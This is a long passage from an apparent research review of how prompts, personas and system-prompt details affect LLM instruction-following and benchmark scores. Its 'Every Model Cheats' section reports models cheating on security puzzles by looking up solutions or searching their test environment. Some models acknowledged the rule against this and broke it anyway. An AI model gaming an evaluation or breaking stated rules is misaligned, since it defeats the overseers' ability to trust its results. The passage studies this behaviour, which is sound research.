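If a persona helps with some requests and harms others, a model could use it only where it helps. Hu and colleagues built a method called PRISM to do this. The model writes questions suited to each persona, answers them with and without the persona, and compares the two answers. The persona's answer counts as better only if the model prefers it regardless of which answer is shown first. Hu and colleagues then train a small add-on to reproduce the better answers without the persona prompt, and a gate that turns the add-on on or off for each request.

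For Qwen, PRISM kept MMLU accuracy at 71.7%, raised the average refusal rate from 60.3% to 63.7%, and raised the MT-Bench average from 7.56 to 7.76. The gate activated the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions but 73–78% of the safety prompts.

PRISM is a sensible approach for a product, but it doesn't settle which hypothesis is right. It protects the MMLU score mostly by leaving the persona behaviour off, so it doesn't show that a model can recall facts as well with a persona as without one.

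How the model compares its answers also matters. In an earlier version, the model graded each answer separately, and Mistral preferred the mathematics persona's answer in 68 of 100 cases. Yet the same persona lowered Mistral's mathematics score from the independent judge by almost 3 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that Mistral was rewarding longer answers. A model's grades of its own answers are therefore poor evidence that a persona helped it.

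### System prompts and reliable obedience

Dong and colleagues' December 2025 study measured instruction-following directly. They expanded each IFEval prompt into a group of ten by rewording the request, adding a harmless extra requirement, or slightly changing the task or its constraints. A model passed a group only if it met the tested requirements in all ten prompts. On this stricter test, GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, Llama-3.3-70B's from 92.1% to 71.0%, and Qwen3-8B's from 87.6% to 58.8%.

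They then compared six system prompts. One was the default, one described a Python programmer, and one called the model highly skilled at following the user's instructions. The other three described the user and told the model to adjust its response to that person. The default usually worked best. Some user descriptions lowered the share of groups passed by up to 8.2%, and telling the model it was good at following instructions did not help.

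The prompt that harmed Qwen3-8B but hardly affected Llama-3.3-70B described a finance manager interested in inventory accounting. Llama followed instructions better even without the prompt, so the result fits the hypothesis that weaker instruction-followers are more easily harmed. But Llama is also about nine times as large and comes from a different company, and either difference could explain the result. The test doesn't score knowledge, so it can't show whether the prompt interfered with recall.

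Adding requirements to the user's message produces a similar pattern. Dong and colleagues gave models groups of four prompts, the original and three variants. When the variants only reworded the request, GPT-5 passed 90.4% of groups, Llama-3.3-70B 88.9% and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B 41.4%. When each variant added a requirement, the rates fell to 86.5%, 80.0% and 33.3%, even though the scorer checked only the original requirements. GPT-5, the strongest instruction-follower of the three, lost about 4% of its passes, while Llama lost 10% and Qwen3-0.6B lost 20%.

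In an older test, even strong models failed to follow many rules at once. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 simple rules, each requiring the model to output certain text under a certain condition. The pass rates of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1 all approached zero as the number of rules rose, although the rules did not conflict and nobody was trying to trick the models. The real system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contained an average of 5.1 such rules.

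A steep fall is unsurprising if breaking one rule fails the whole test. A model that obeys each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, would obey all 20 only 12% of the time. These results date from early 2025 and should not be applied to current models. They also concern obedience, so they do not show that a long list of rules makes a model forget facts.

Mu and colleagues also found that models that can follow a constraint in the user's message don't always follow it in the system prompt. IFEval puts its constraints in the user's message, so a model's score may be a poor guide to how strongly it responds to a system prompt.

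### Which parts of a prompt help or harm

The content of an instruction may matter as much as the model's ability to follow it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, built 1,000 system prompts by combining up to 30 short instructions at random. They tested these on Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using questions on academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgment in five languages. A regression then estimated how each type of instruction was related to accuracy:

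| Type of instruction | Example | Coefficient for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Let's think step by step." | +0.026 |
| Emotion | "This is important to my career." | +0.021 |
| Scenario | "You will receive a $200 tip if you answer correctly." | +0.012 |
| Role | "You are a mathematician." | −0.015 |
| Behaviour | "Ask follow-up questions before answering." | −0.021 |
| Style | "Write a humorous answer." | −0.047 |
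| Choice of language | "Use English for technical terms when necessary." | −0.122 |

All seven are statistically significant. Instructions about safety, good qualities and ignoring earlier rules had no significant relationship with accuracy.

The harmful types suggest how following instructions can lower a score. A model that asks a follow-up question before answering may be doing as instructed, but the question earns no credit on an exam. Zhang and colleagues also read some of the outputs and found that style, role and behaviour instructions sometimes led models to put style ahead of the task. In these cases, following the instruction hurt the model's work on the task, and a model that ignored it would have avoided the problem.

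The regression can't show whether models that follow instructions better suffered more, because it combines the three models. A separate comparison of five Qwen2.5 models suggests that the best prompt depends on model size. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts by how well they worked for each model. The rankings for the 7B and 14B models had a correlation of 0.70, and even those for the 3B and 32B models had a correlation of 0.53. But the correlations between the 1.5B model's ranking and those of the larger models were only 0.25 to 0.31.

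This resembles Cheng and Mastropaolo's coding result, in which the 1.5B model was also the exception. The smallest model may respond to instructions differently, or its scores may be noisier. If most prompts had little real effect on it, chance would largely determine how the prompts ranked.

### An instruction not to cheat

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026) tested obedience in much newer models. It gave 22 models 23 computer-security puzzles and tools that included web search. A model is meant to solve each puzzle by breaking into a system and finding a hidden piece of text, but it can cheat by looking up a published solution or searching its own test environment for the answer.

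Each model attempted every puzzle under each of three system prompts: one with no rule against cheating, a "standard" one that told it to solve the puzzle legitimately, and a "severe" one that listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure. A judge model, a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer then checked the records for cheating. On average, models tried to cheat on 33.0% of puzzles with no rule, 18.6% with the standard prompt and 8.5% with the severe prompt.

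The effect differed greatly between models. These are the numbers of puzzles, out of 23, on which five of them tried to cheat:

| Model | No rule | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 4 | 4 | 4 |

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) is a paper with a shorter blog post of the same title. The blog post reports that the rule increased cheating in four models, which it calls "backfire effects". The full paper doesn't support this, because it describes the small increases as within the normal variation between runs. Even when a model didn't cheat in either of two conditions, its result on a puzzle changed between them 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore advise readers not to interpret differences of four puzzles or fewer.

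Gemini 3 Flash is the only model that tried to cheat on more puzzles with one of the rules than without a rule, rising from 7 puzzles to 16. If the 16 included all of the original 7, which is the most favourable case for a real effect, an exact paired test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004. That is above the threshold of about 0.002 needed after correcting for 21 models. The increase also coincided with unusually long sessions and disappeared with the severe rule.

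The evidence that models respond by different amounts is much stronger. With the standard rule, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 13 fewer puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash on 9 more. The difference between these effects is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance, even though these are the two models with the most extreme effects.

Obeying the standard rule didn't seem to make models worse at the puzzles. The 21 models with valid results in all three conditions found the answer 205 times without a rule and 204 times with the standard one, while successes that involved cheating fell from 75 to 30. With the severe rule, the total fell to 181, almost entirely because successes that involved cheating fell again, to 8. Honest successes went from 174 under the standard rule to 173 under the severe one.

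Claude Opus 4.8 is a possible exception. It solved 20 puzzles with the standard rule and 14 with the severe one, with no cheating in either result. The severe rule may have made it too cautious. But the paired test gives a p-value of at least 0.03, and with 21 models tested, one could easily show a drop like this by chance.

Some models also mentioned the rule in their reasoning and then broke it, once with the standard rule and seven times with the severe one. Understanding an instruction therefore doesn't guarantee obeying it. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how many puzzles a model solved and how often it tried to cheat, so solving a task and obeying an instruction seem to be separate abilities here.

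The study is weaker evidence about the interference hypothesis. Its rule restricted how the models could find an answer and didn't ask them to adopt a persona or style, so there was less reason to expect it to disturb their recall.

### An experiment that could decide between the hypotheses

A better test would use one base model and vary only the amount of instruction training. Researchers would save copies of the model during training, then measure how well each copy follows instructions in a system prompt and how much a persona changes its MMLU score. If the drop in score shrinks as instruction-following improves, the weak-follower hypothesis is right for that persona; if the drop grows, the interference hypothesis is right.

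Dong and colleagues' training experiment could serve as a template. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 312 steps on variants of IFEval prompts and saved a copy every 20 steps. The share of groups passed rose from 34.8% to over 45% after 200 steps. The same amount of training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, slightly lowered it. Comparing the two sets of copies would help separate the effect of better instruction-following from that of extra training. But Qwen2.5-7B had already been trained to follow instructions, so the new experiment should start from an earlier version of the model.

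Each copy should answer the same questions with several system prompts:

- the default prompt and an empty one
- a persona, once in the system prompt and once in the user's message
- a neutral passage of the same length as the persona
- an instruction that has nothing to do with the answer, such as a ban on one word

The neutral passage would show how much of the harm comes from length alone. Researchers could use the banned word to check whether a copy obeyed and whether obeying made its answers worse. They should also score both the log-probabilities and the written replies. If the persona lowers only the log-probability score, the model probably hasn't lost access to the facts.

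MMLU has enough questions to compare a persona's effects on two copies of a model. If the persona changes whether 10% of the 14,042 answers are right, the standard error of its effect on each copy is at most √(0.10/14,042), or about 0.27 points. The standard error of the difference between the two effects would be about 0.4 points, so a 1-point difference would be detectable. A single training run could still be unusual, so the researchers should repeat the training with different random seeds and at least one other base model.

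## How prompt sensitivity is measured

**Prompt sensitivity** is how much a model's results change when the prompt changes but the task doesn't. Some measures compare only the model's overall scores across prompts, and others compare its results on individual questions, so a model can seem stable on one measure and unstable on another. The main studies below varied the user's message, but the same measures work for system prompts.

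### Range and standard deviation

The range is a model's best score across prompts minus its worst. The best-known figure comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that formatting changes alone, such as different casing, spaces or separators, could change the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, by up to 76 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) still cites the figure as a warning about leaderboards. But it is the largest range the researchers found, so it doesn't show what is typical, and it is weak evidence about current models.

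The range also grows with the number of prompts. If a model's scores with different prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected range is:

| Prompts tried | Expected range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 6.2 points |
| 100 | 10.0 points |

A range of scores from 100 prompts is not comparable with a range from five, because testing more prompts tends to widen the range. For the same reason, developers can raise a model's reported score by trying many variants and reporting only the best. Messing estimates that the best of ten variants would gain 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

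The standard deviation across prompts uses every score and doesn't grow steadily as the tester adds prompts. However, it doesn't show whether the variation comes from one bad prompt or from all of them. Ten prompts have a standard deviation of 6.3 points if nine score 80% and one scores 60%, or if the scores are spread evenly between about 71% and 89%. In the first case, the tester can avoid the bad prompt.

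Both measures include some noise. If switching between two equally good prompts changes 50 of 500 answers, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the scores will typically differ by about 1.4 percentage points.

The range and standard deviation of each model's scores can't be used to detect a prompt-by-model interaction. If model A scores 70% with one prompt and 74% with another, and model B scores 74% and 70% with the same prompts, both have the same range and standard deviation. But A goes from 4 points behind B to 4 points ahead, a change of 8 points.

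Sensitivity also depends on the task. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that separating the instruction from a one-sentence input lowered accuracy on two text-classification tests by 6 to 47 points for all five models tested, but had no effect on two reasoning tests. In a wider comparison of ten open models with five prompts each, the correlation between a model's size and its spread across prompts ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across tests. With only ten models, even 0.47 could easily be chance, so these results are not good evidence that size affects sensitivity.

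### The share of variance within questions

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measure changes on individual questions. Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, D the question and P the prompt. The variance of Y then has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first part is the variance between questions, after averaging each question's results over the prompts. It is large when some questions are much harder than others. The second part is the variance of each question's results across the prompts, averaged over the questions. It is large when the model gets the same question right with some prompts and wrong with others. Romanou and colleagues divide the second part by the total variance and call the result a brittleness score.

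Suppose a model answers four questions under three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Variance across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.222 |
| Question 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.222 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% | 58% | 0.111 on average |

Seven of the 12 answers are right, so the total variance is 7/12 × 5/12, or 0.243. The within-question part is 0.111, which is 46% of the total. The other 0.132 comes from differences in difficulty between the questions.

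The range here is 25 points, but a tester who tried only prompts 2 and 3 would get a range of zero, because both have 50% accuracy. The two prompts still disagree on two of the four questions, and the within-question share for them alone is 50%.

The within-question part has two components. The variance of the three accuracies is 0.014, and the remaining 0.097 comes from prompts changing which questions the model gets right, beyond any change in its overall score. The 46% share includes both, so it can be high even if every prompt gives the same accuracy.

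A high share can also mean that the test is too hard. If a model guesses every answer, nearly all its variance will be within questions.

The share doesn't count a change from one wrong answer to another either. If the model answered question 2 with "A", "C" and "D", its results would still be 0, 0 and 0. *What Did I Do Wrong?* proposes a measure called sensitivity that would count this change. Sensitivity tracks how a model's predictions vary across rephrasings of the prompt, so it can be computed without the right answers. A second measure, consistency, tracks how predictions vary across rephrasings for items in the same class.

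*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) starts from each question's probability of success across different wordings. In its example, a model answers four questions under three prompts, with success probabilities of 1, 0, 2/3 and 2/3. The model gets 75% of the questions right with at least one prompt but 25% right with all three.

Models can rank in opposite orders on these two figures. Suppose model A has an independent 60% chance of answering each question correctly with each of three prompts, while model B answers the same 60% of questions correctly with every prompt and always fails the rest. Both have an accuracy of 60%. But A gets 94% of the questions right with at least one prompt and 22% right with all three, while B gets 60% on both measures. B is the better choice for a product that has to work however users phrase their requests.

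### Prompt effects and reruns

A model may also give different answers when it receives the same prompt twice. If it gets a question right 80% of the time with every prompt, the prompt has no effect on its accuracy on that question. But if a test runs three prompts once each, the scores could easily be 1, 0 and 1, and the question would look sensitive to the prompt.

To separate the two, the tester has to run each prompt several times. The appendix to *Brittlebench* gives the formula, with R for the run:

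Var(Y) = Var_D(E_{P,R}[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(E_R[Y | D, P])] + E_{D,P}[Var_R(Y | D, P)]

The last part is the variance between reruns. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and assumed this variance was close to zero because their models chose tokens almost deterministically. They therefore describe their shares as upper bounds.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each combination of model, reasoning method and task 30 times. In a test of several methods, scores varied about as much at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most probable token, as at 0.7. Rerunning a whole test changed its average score only modestly, but enough to affect comparisons. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs, so a single run would have given the wrong order about one time in eight.

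### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues released *Brittlebench* in March 2026 and revised it in October. The main tests covered GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU and GPQA. They all used the same system prompt, which allowed the model to reason and told it to put the letter of its final answer inside an answer tag. A program read only that tag.

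The researchers changed the user's message in 15 ways, in four groups:

- changes to words, such as typos, missing short words or extra spaces
- padding, with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text
- added material, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
- paraphrases

A GPT-5 judge, which agreed with human annotators 94% of the time, checked whether the riskiest changes to words left the questions answerable and found a problem in only five of 2,400 altered questions. But an answerable question can still be harder to read, and the typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of an error.

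These are the average accuracies on the six tests without worked examples, and the change in points from four of the alterations:

| Model | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Changed syntax | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −9.3 | −0.8 | −5.7 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −4.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | −8.5 | −16.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
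| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | −9.3 | −7.2 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −6.7 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | −7.1 | −10.5 | +2.4 | −5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −21.6 | +1.8 | −14.8 |

The smallest Llama model had the largest drop, about 21 points, when the text was in quotation marks. With worked examples in the prompt, the quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 27 points. The two commercial models lost less than 2 points from the quotation marks.

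Typos harmed every model, but paraphrases that changed the syntax lowered GPT-5's score and raised those of the two Llama 3.1 models. But the evidence that paraphrases affect these models in opposite ways is fairly weak. Romanou and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's largest loss from any paraphrase on random redraws of the six tests and got a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points. Llama-3.1-70B's gain became a loss of about 4 points when the prompt included worked examples.

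Across the original prompt and all 15 alterations, GPT-5's average accuracy has a range of 10.2 points and a standard deviation of 2.8. Claude's range is 8.0 points, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Claude scored higher than GPT-5 with every version of the prompt, but its lead varied from 2.7 points with extra spaces to 10.0 with changed syntax.

The within-question share was roughly half for most of the open models, large and small, and more than about 25% for the commercial ones. It was over half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences in difficulty between questions accounted for most of the variance on the other four tests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that MMLU and GPQA are saturated, meaning that many models now understand the questions about equally well. That seems a poor explanation for GPQA, which is hard for the smaller models. Guessing could also produce a high share.

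Unreadable answers probably account for part of these results. When the prompt used worked examples and quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, below the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. The likely reason is that many of its replies lacked a letter in the required tag. It is much less likely that the model systematically chose wrong answers.

A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 suggests the same. It left out questions where the program couldn't find an answer, and Claude's accuracy on unaltered questions was 92%, compared with 78.6% in the main results. Typos, missing short words and extra spaces lowered accuracy by 2.8 points in this analysis and by an average of 5.1 points in the main one. This comparison is rough because the two analyses may also weight the tests differently. Asking Claude to write out its reasoning reduced the loss from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

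The clearest opposite effects appeared on GSM8K, the grade-school math test that Khan also used. Adding material such as a persona or an emotional appeal raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.8% to 65.6% and lowered Qwen3-32B's from 65.1% to 53.7%. This turned an 11-point lead for Qwen into a 12-point lead for Llama. The test has over 1,300 problems, so differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

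They may still not reflect mathematical ability. Both original scores are suspiciously low, since GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, scored 86% on Khan's sample of 100 problems when given only the questions. The scoring program probably missed many correct answers, and the added text may have changed how often each model wrote its answer in a form the program could read.

A model can also copy errors from a prompt into its reply. On HumanEval, a programming test, changes to words in the prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. When the prompt contained split words, the model sometimes split words in its code too, so the program didn't run.

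Romanou and colleagues also report that a single alteration changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. Even a swap between two nearly equal models counts as a change, so this figure makes the effect look larger than it is. For most alterations without worked examples, the average rank correlation with the original order was between 0.80 and 0.91. Swapping one adjacent pair among six models gives a correlation of 0.94. Quotation marks and line breaks had a larger effect, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. Romanou and colleagues did not rerun the original prompt, so we don't know how often the order would have changed without any alteration.

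### Total evaluation error

Messing (April 2026, revised several times through November) studies how uncertain a reported score is. The framework, called total evaluation error, covers the choice of questions, the prompt's wording, the temperature, differences between models or judges, and reruns. Messing tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 on 200 MMLU questions, with no system prompt and the instructions in the user's message.

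Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the same instruction, and the terms involving the prompt made up only 2.7% of the variance of the estimated accuracy. Including a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, would have raised this share to 70%. A single prompt that affects format compliance can therefore contribute more error than all other sources combined.

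An appendix breaks down the variance of single answers with five wordings:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Some questions are harder than others | 49.6% |
| Different models find different questions hard | 20.6% |
| Answers change between reruns | 19.8% |
| The wording changes which questions models get right | 7.6% |
| The wording affects models differently | 1.5% |
| The wording changes overall accuracy | 0.5% |
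| Some models are better than others | 0.5% |

The prompt-by-model interaction accounts for 1.5% of the variance, three times as much as the wording's general effect (0.5%), and has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Two of the three models hardly responded to the wording, so most of the interaction must come from the third. If the fifth wording was the one without the letter instruction, format compliance is the likely cause.

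### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

The within-question share is up to half in *Brittlebench* but 2.7% in Messing's study, partly because the two studies changed the prompt in different ways. *Brittlebench* included heavy typos and padding, while Messing had a Claude model reword an instruction without changing its meaning. Paraphrases alone had little effect in *Brittlebench* too, changing Claude Opus 4.5's and Qwen3-32B's scores by at most 0.5 points, although GPT-5 lost about 5.

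In both studies, the result depends on the choice of prompts. Romanou and colleagues note that harsher alterations would automatically raise the shares they report. Messing considers the measured prompt sensitivity a lower bound, since people would probably write more varied prompts than a language model does.

Reruns also matter because they separate random variation from the effect of wording. Messing repeated each call eight times and found that the three sources involving the wording account for 9.6% of the variance of single answers, while reruns account for 19.8%. With only one run per prompt, both would have looked like effects of the prompt, for a total of about 29%. Some of the rerun variance comes from Messing's higher temperatures, so the assumption in *Brittlebench* is probably less wrong than these figures suggest.

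The most important difference is that *Brittlebench* measures the variance of single answers, while Messing's 2.7% concerns the variance of an average. If the test in the four-question example had 500 questions with the same variance figures, and all four prompts gave the same accuracy, question difficulty would contribute 0.132/500 to the variance of the average score. Prompts would contribute only 0.111/(500 × 4), because the changes they cause partly cancel out across the four prompts as well as the 500 questions. For the same model, the prompt's share would be 46% for single answers and 17% for the average.

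### Dividing a budget between questions and prompts

Changes in overall accuracy don't cancel out across questions. If a prompt lowers a model's accuracy by 2 points, asking more questions with that prompt will only measure the lower accuracy more precisely. For one model at a fixed temperature, Messing's formula simplifies to:

variance of the score = Q/N + W/V + I/(NV) + E/(NVR)

Here N is the number of questions, V is the number of wordings, and R is the number of runs for each combination of question and wording. Q, W, I and E are variances: Q comes from question difficulty, W from the wording's effect on overall accuracy, I from the wording changing which questions the model gets right, and E from reruns. N appears in every term except W/V.

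Suppose a model scores about 80%, with Q = 0.13, I = 0.02, E = 0.01 and one run of each combination. Let W be 0.0004, so the wording's effect on accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard errors are:

| Questions | Wordings | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.2 points |
| 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1.9 points |
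| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.7 points |

With one prompt wording, the standard error stays at 2 points or more, however many questions are used. The usual formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.3 points for 20,000 questions, which is about seven times too small. Testing two wordings with 1,000 questions each gives a more precise result than testing one wording with 20,000, and uses a tenth as many questions.

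If the tester can collect B answers in total, the variance is lowest when V, the number of wordings, is about √(WB/Q). In this example that is √(0.0004 × 2,000/0.13), or about 2.5, so two or three wordings are best.

Messing recommends estimating these quantities with a small pilot in which the model answers every question several times with each wording. A pilot with 30 questions, two wordings and three runs takes 180 calls, costs less than a dollar and can show which source of error is largest. Three wordings and five runs give usable estimates of each source. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US standards agency NIST, also recommend statistical models that separate the sources of variance in benchmark results.

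A pilot this small is only a rough guide. Messing used part of the data from a test of political ideology ratings to predict the variance of the full test. The prediction was within 6% when judges compared pairs of answers but 26% too low when they rated single answers. In both cases the pilot still identified the largest source of error. On MMLU, using such projections to decide how to divide the same number of calls roughly halved the error measured against the answer key.

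Testing more prompt wordings isn't always the best use of an evaluation budget. In the ideology test, doubling the number of questions would have reduced the variance by about 40%, while adding two more wordings would have reduced it by only about 6%, because wording had very little effect on overall scores.

When testers compare two models on the same questions and prompts, a prompt's wording changes the gap between their scores only if it affects the models differently, which is called a prompt-by-model interaction. If wording shifts each model's score with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently of the other's, the gap measured with one wording has a standard error of at least √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. Asking more questions can't reduce this minimum, but averaging over four wordings would halve it to 1.4 points.

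## When a change of prompt changes which model ranks first

The gap between two models changes only when a change of prompt affects their scores differently, which is called a prompt-by-model interaction. A prompt that lowers every score by 10 points therefore doesn't change their order. Two models swap places only when the interaction favours the model that was behind and is larger than the original gap between them.

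### How often two models swap places

Suppose that, averaged over many prompts, model A scores d points higher than model B. With any single prompt, each model's score differs from its own average by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ. If these amounts follow a normal distribution and are unrelated between the two models, the gap has a standard deviation of σ√2. B then scores higher than A with probability

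P(swap) = Φ(−d / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 1 point:

| Average gap between the models | Share of prompts that reverse their order |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36% |
| 1 point | 24% |
| 2 points | 8% |
| 3 points | 2% |
| 5 points | 0.02% |

Models 1 point apart swap ranks on about 24% of prompts, while models 5 points apart almost never do. If two testers each choose a prompt at random to compare two models 1 point apart, there is about a 36% chance (2 × 0.24 × 0.76) that they will disagree about which model is better.

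The chance of a swap depends on the ratio of d to σ, so a 5-point lead is no safer than a 1-point lead if σ is also five times as large. It also depends on whether prompts that help one model tend to help the other. If the two models' prompt effects have correlation r, the standard deviation of the gap is σ√(2(1 − r)). For models 1 point apart, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance of a swap from 24% to 16%, and a correlation of 1 lowers it to zero.

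In a ranking of ten models spaced 1 point apart, a typical prompt would reverse about two of the nine neighbouring pairs. Some change in the order is therefore normal, which helps explain why Romanou and colleagues found a change in 63% of cases.

### A system prompt that differs only in the date

The most direct evidence about system prompts and rankings comes from *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine open models a system prompt with "Current date:" and a date. It repeated the same tests for every date in 2024, changing only the date, and used a language model to check that none of the questions depended on it.

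This is a realistic change. The chat templates of Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss insert the current date above whatever system prompt the developer writes. Qwen3's template doesn't, but when the researchers called a Qwen3 model through OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, it gave the current date despite having an empty system prompt and no internet access. The provider had presumably added the date. A tester who runs the same benchmark on different days may therefore use different system prompts without knowing it.

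For the multiple-choice tests, the researchers used log-probability scoring. For mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval), the models wrote out their answers. The table gives the difference in points between each model's best and worst dates:

| Model | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.11 | 4.53 | 9.85 | 7.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.46 | 3.54 | 7.58 | 5.49 |
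| Gemma 3 4B | 1.75 | 3.03 | 8.33 | 6.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.38 | 4.04 | 3.03 | 3.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.46 | 2.53 | 6.06 | 2.44 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 2.11 | 2.43 | 4.55 | 1.83 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.40 | 3.51 | 3.03 | 1.83 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.49 | 4.55 | 12.88 | 7.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.51 | 6.06 | 14.42 | 6.71 |

For the two Gemma 3 models, which have no system role, the date was probably part of the user's message.

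Changing the date in the prompt by one day could change the order of the models. With June 26, 2024, Qwen3-Next ranked first on MMLU and gpt-oss-120b second. With June 27, those two swapped places, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from fifth to third.

No date was better for models in general. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues correlated the accuracies of each pair of models across the year, and the 108 correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.25, centred on zero. Two models were both above or both below their yearly averages on 51% of dates, when chance would give 50%. Because models don't share these effects, a change of date can change their ranking. Some models did get better or worse over the year on a particular test, with correlations between date and accuracy from −0.40 to 0.53. This isn't very surprising, because neighbouring dates share most of their text.

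The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, with reasoning turned off, every day from December 3 to 9, 2025. They left the system prompt empty and relied on OpenAI's servers to add the date. Accuracy varied by up to 4 points on GPQA. Two runs on the same day always gave the same score.

They also tried six wordings of the system prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, from an empty prompt to a description of an expert at answering multiple-choice questions. The standard deviation of its MMLU accuracy was 0.78% of the average, or about half a percentage point, since the model scores about 67%. The standard deviation across dates was also 0.78%, and changing the user's location in the system prompt had an effect of similar size.

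### How large the date effect is

The headline ranges of 6 points on multiple choice and 14 on GSM8K are the largest for any model, and each is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in 366 runs. If scores were normally distributed, the expected range over that many runs would be almost six standard deviations. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU scores have a range of 2.11 points but a standard deviation of only half a point, so its scores on two random dates would typically differ by about 0.6 points.

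The tests were also probably much smaller than the 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,319 GSM8K problems listed in the paper's appendix. After rounding, seven of the nine MMLU ranges in the table are multiples of 1/285, as are all nine ranges from a second experiment with worked examples in the prompt. A random number would match only about 3% of the time. MMLU has 57 subjects, so 285 would be five questions for each. Eight of the nine GSM8K ranges are multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the test used a tenth of the problems. Sampling would make sense, because running all of MMLU for every date and model would take about 46 million answers. The figure of 285 isn't certain, though, because most of the MMLU scores that the paper reports without a date don't fit it.

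On 285 questions, a score of 83% has a standard error of 2.2 points. Without a date in the prompt, gpt-oss-120b scores 83.3% and Qwen3-Next 82.6%, a difference equivalent to two questions. The next three models score 79.8%, 79.4% and 78.1%. All the overnight swaps were between models in the same group, and a test of this size couldn't reliably rank the models within either group on any date.

The average range over the year was 2.3 points on MMLU and 3.8 on GPQA, which is about one standard error on each test. The choice of questions therefore adds at least as much uncertainty as the choice of date. Sampling error didn't cause the variation, though, because the questions were the same on every date, so the date did change some of the answers.

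The date effect would probably shrink on a larger test, because the date seems to change the answers to individual questions, mostly ones where the model was unsure. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen option an average probability of 42% on the MMLU questions where its answer depended on the date, and 84% on the others. If a date made a model better in general, its MMLU and GPQA scores would tend to rise on the same dates, but the correlations between a model's scores on different tests were all between −0.16 and 0.15. If the changes in answers are unrelated across questions, they partly cancel out, and going from 285 questions to 14,042 would divide their effect on the score by √(14,042/285), or about 7. The average MMLU range would then fall from 2.3 points to about 0.3.

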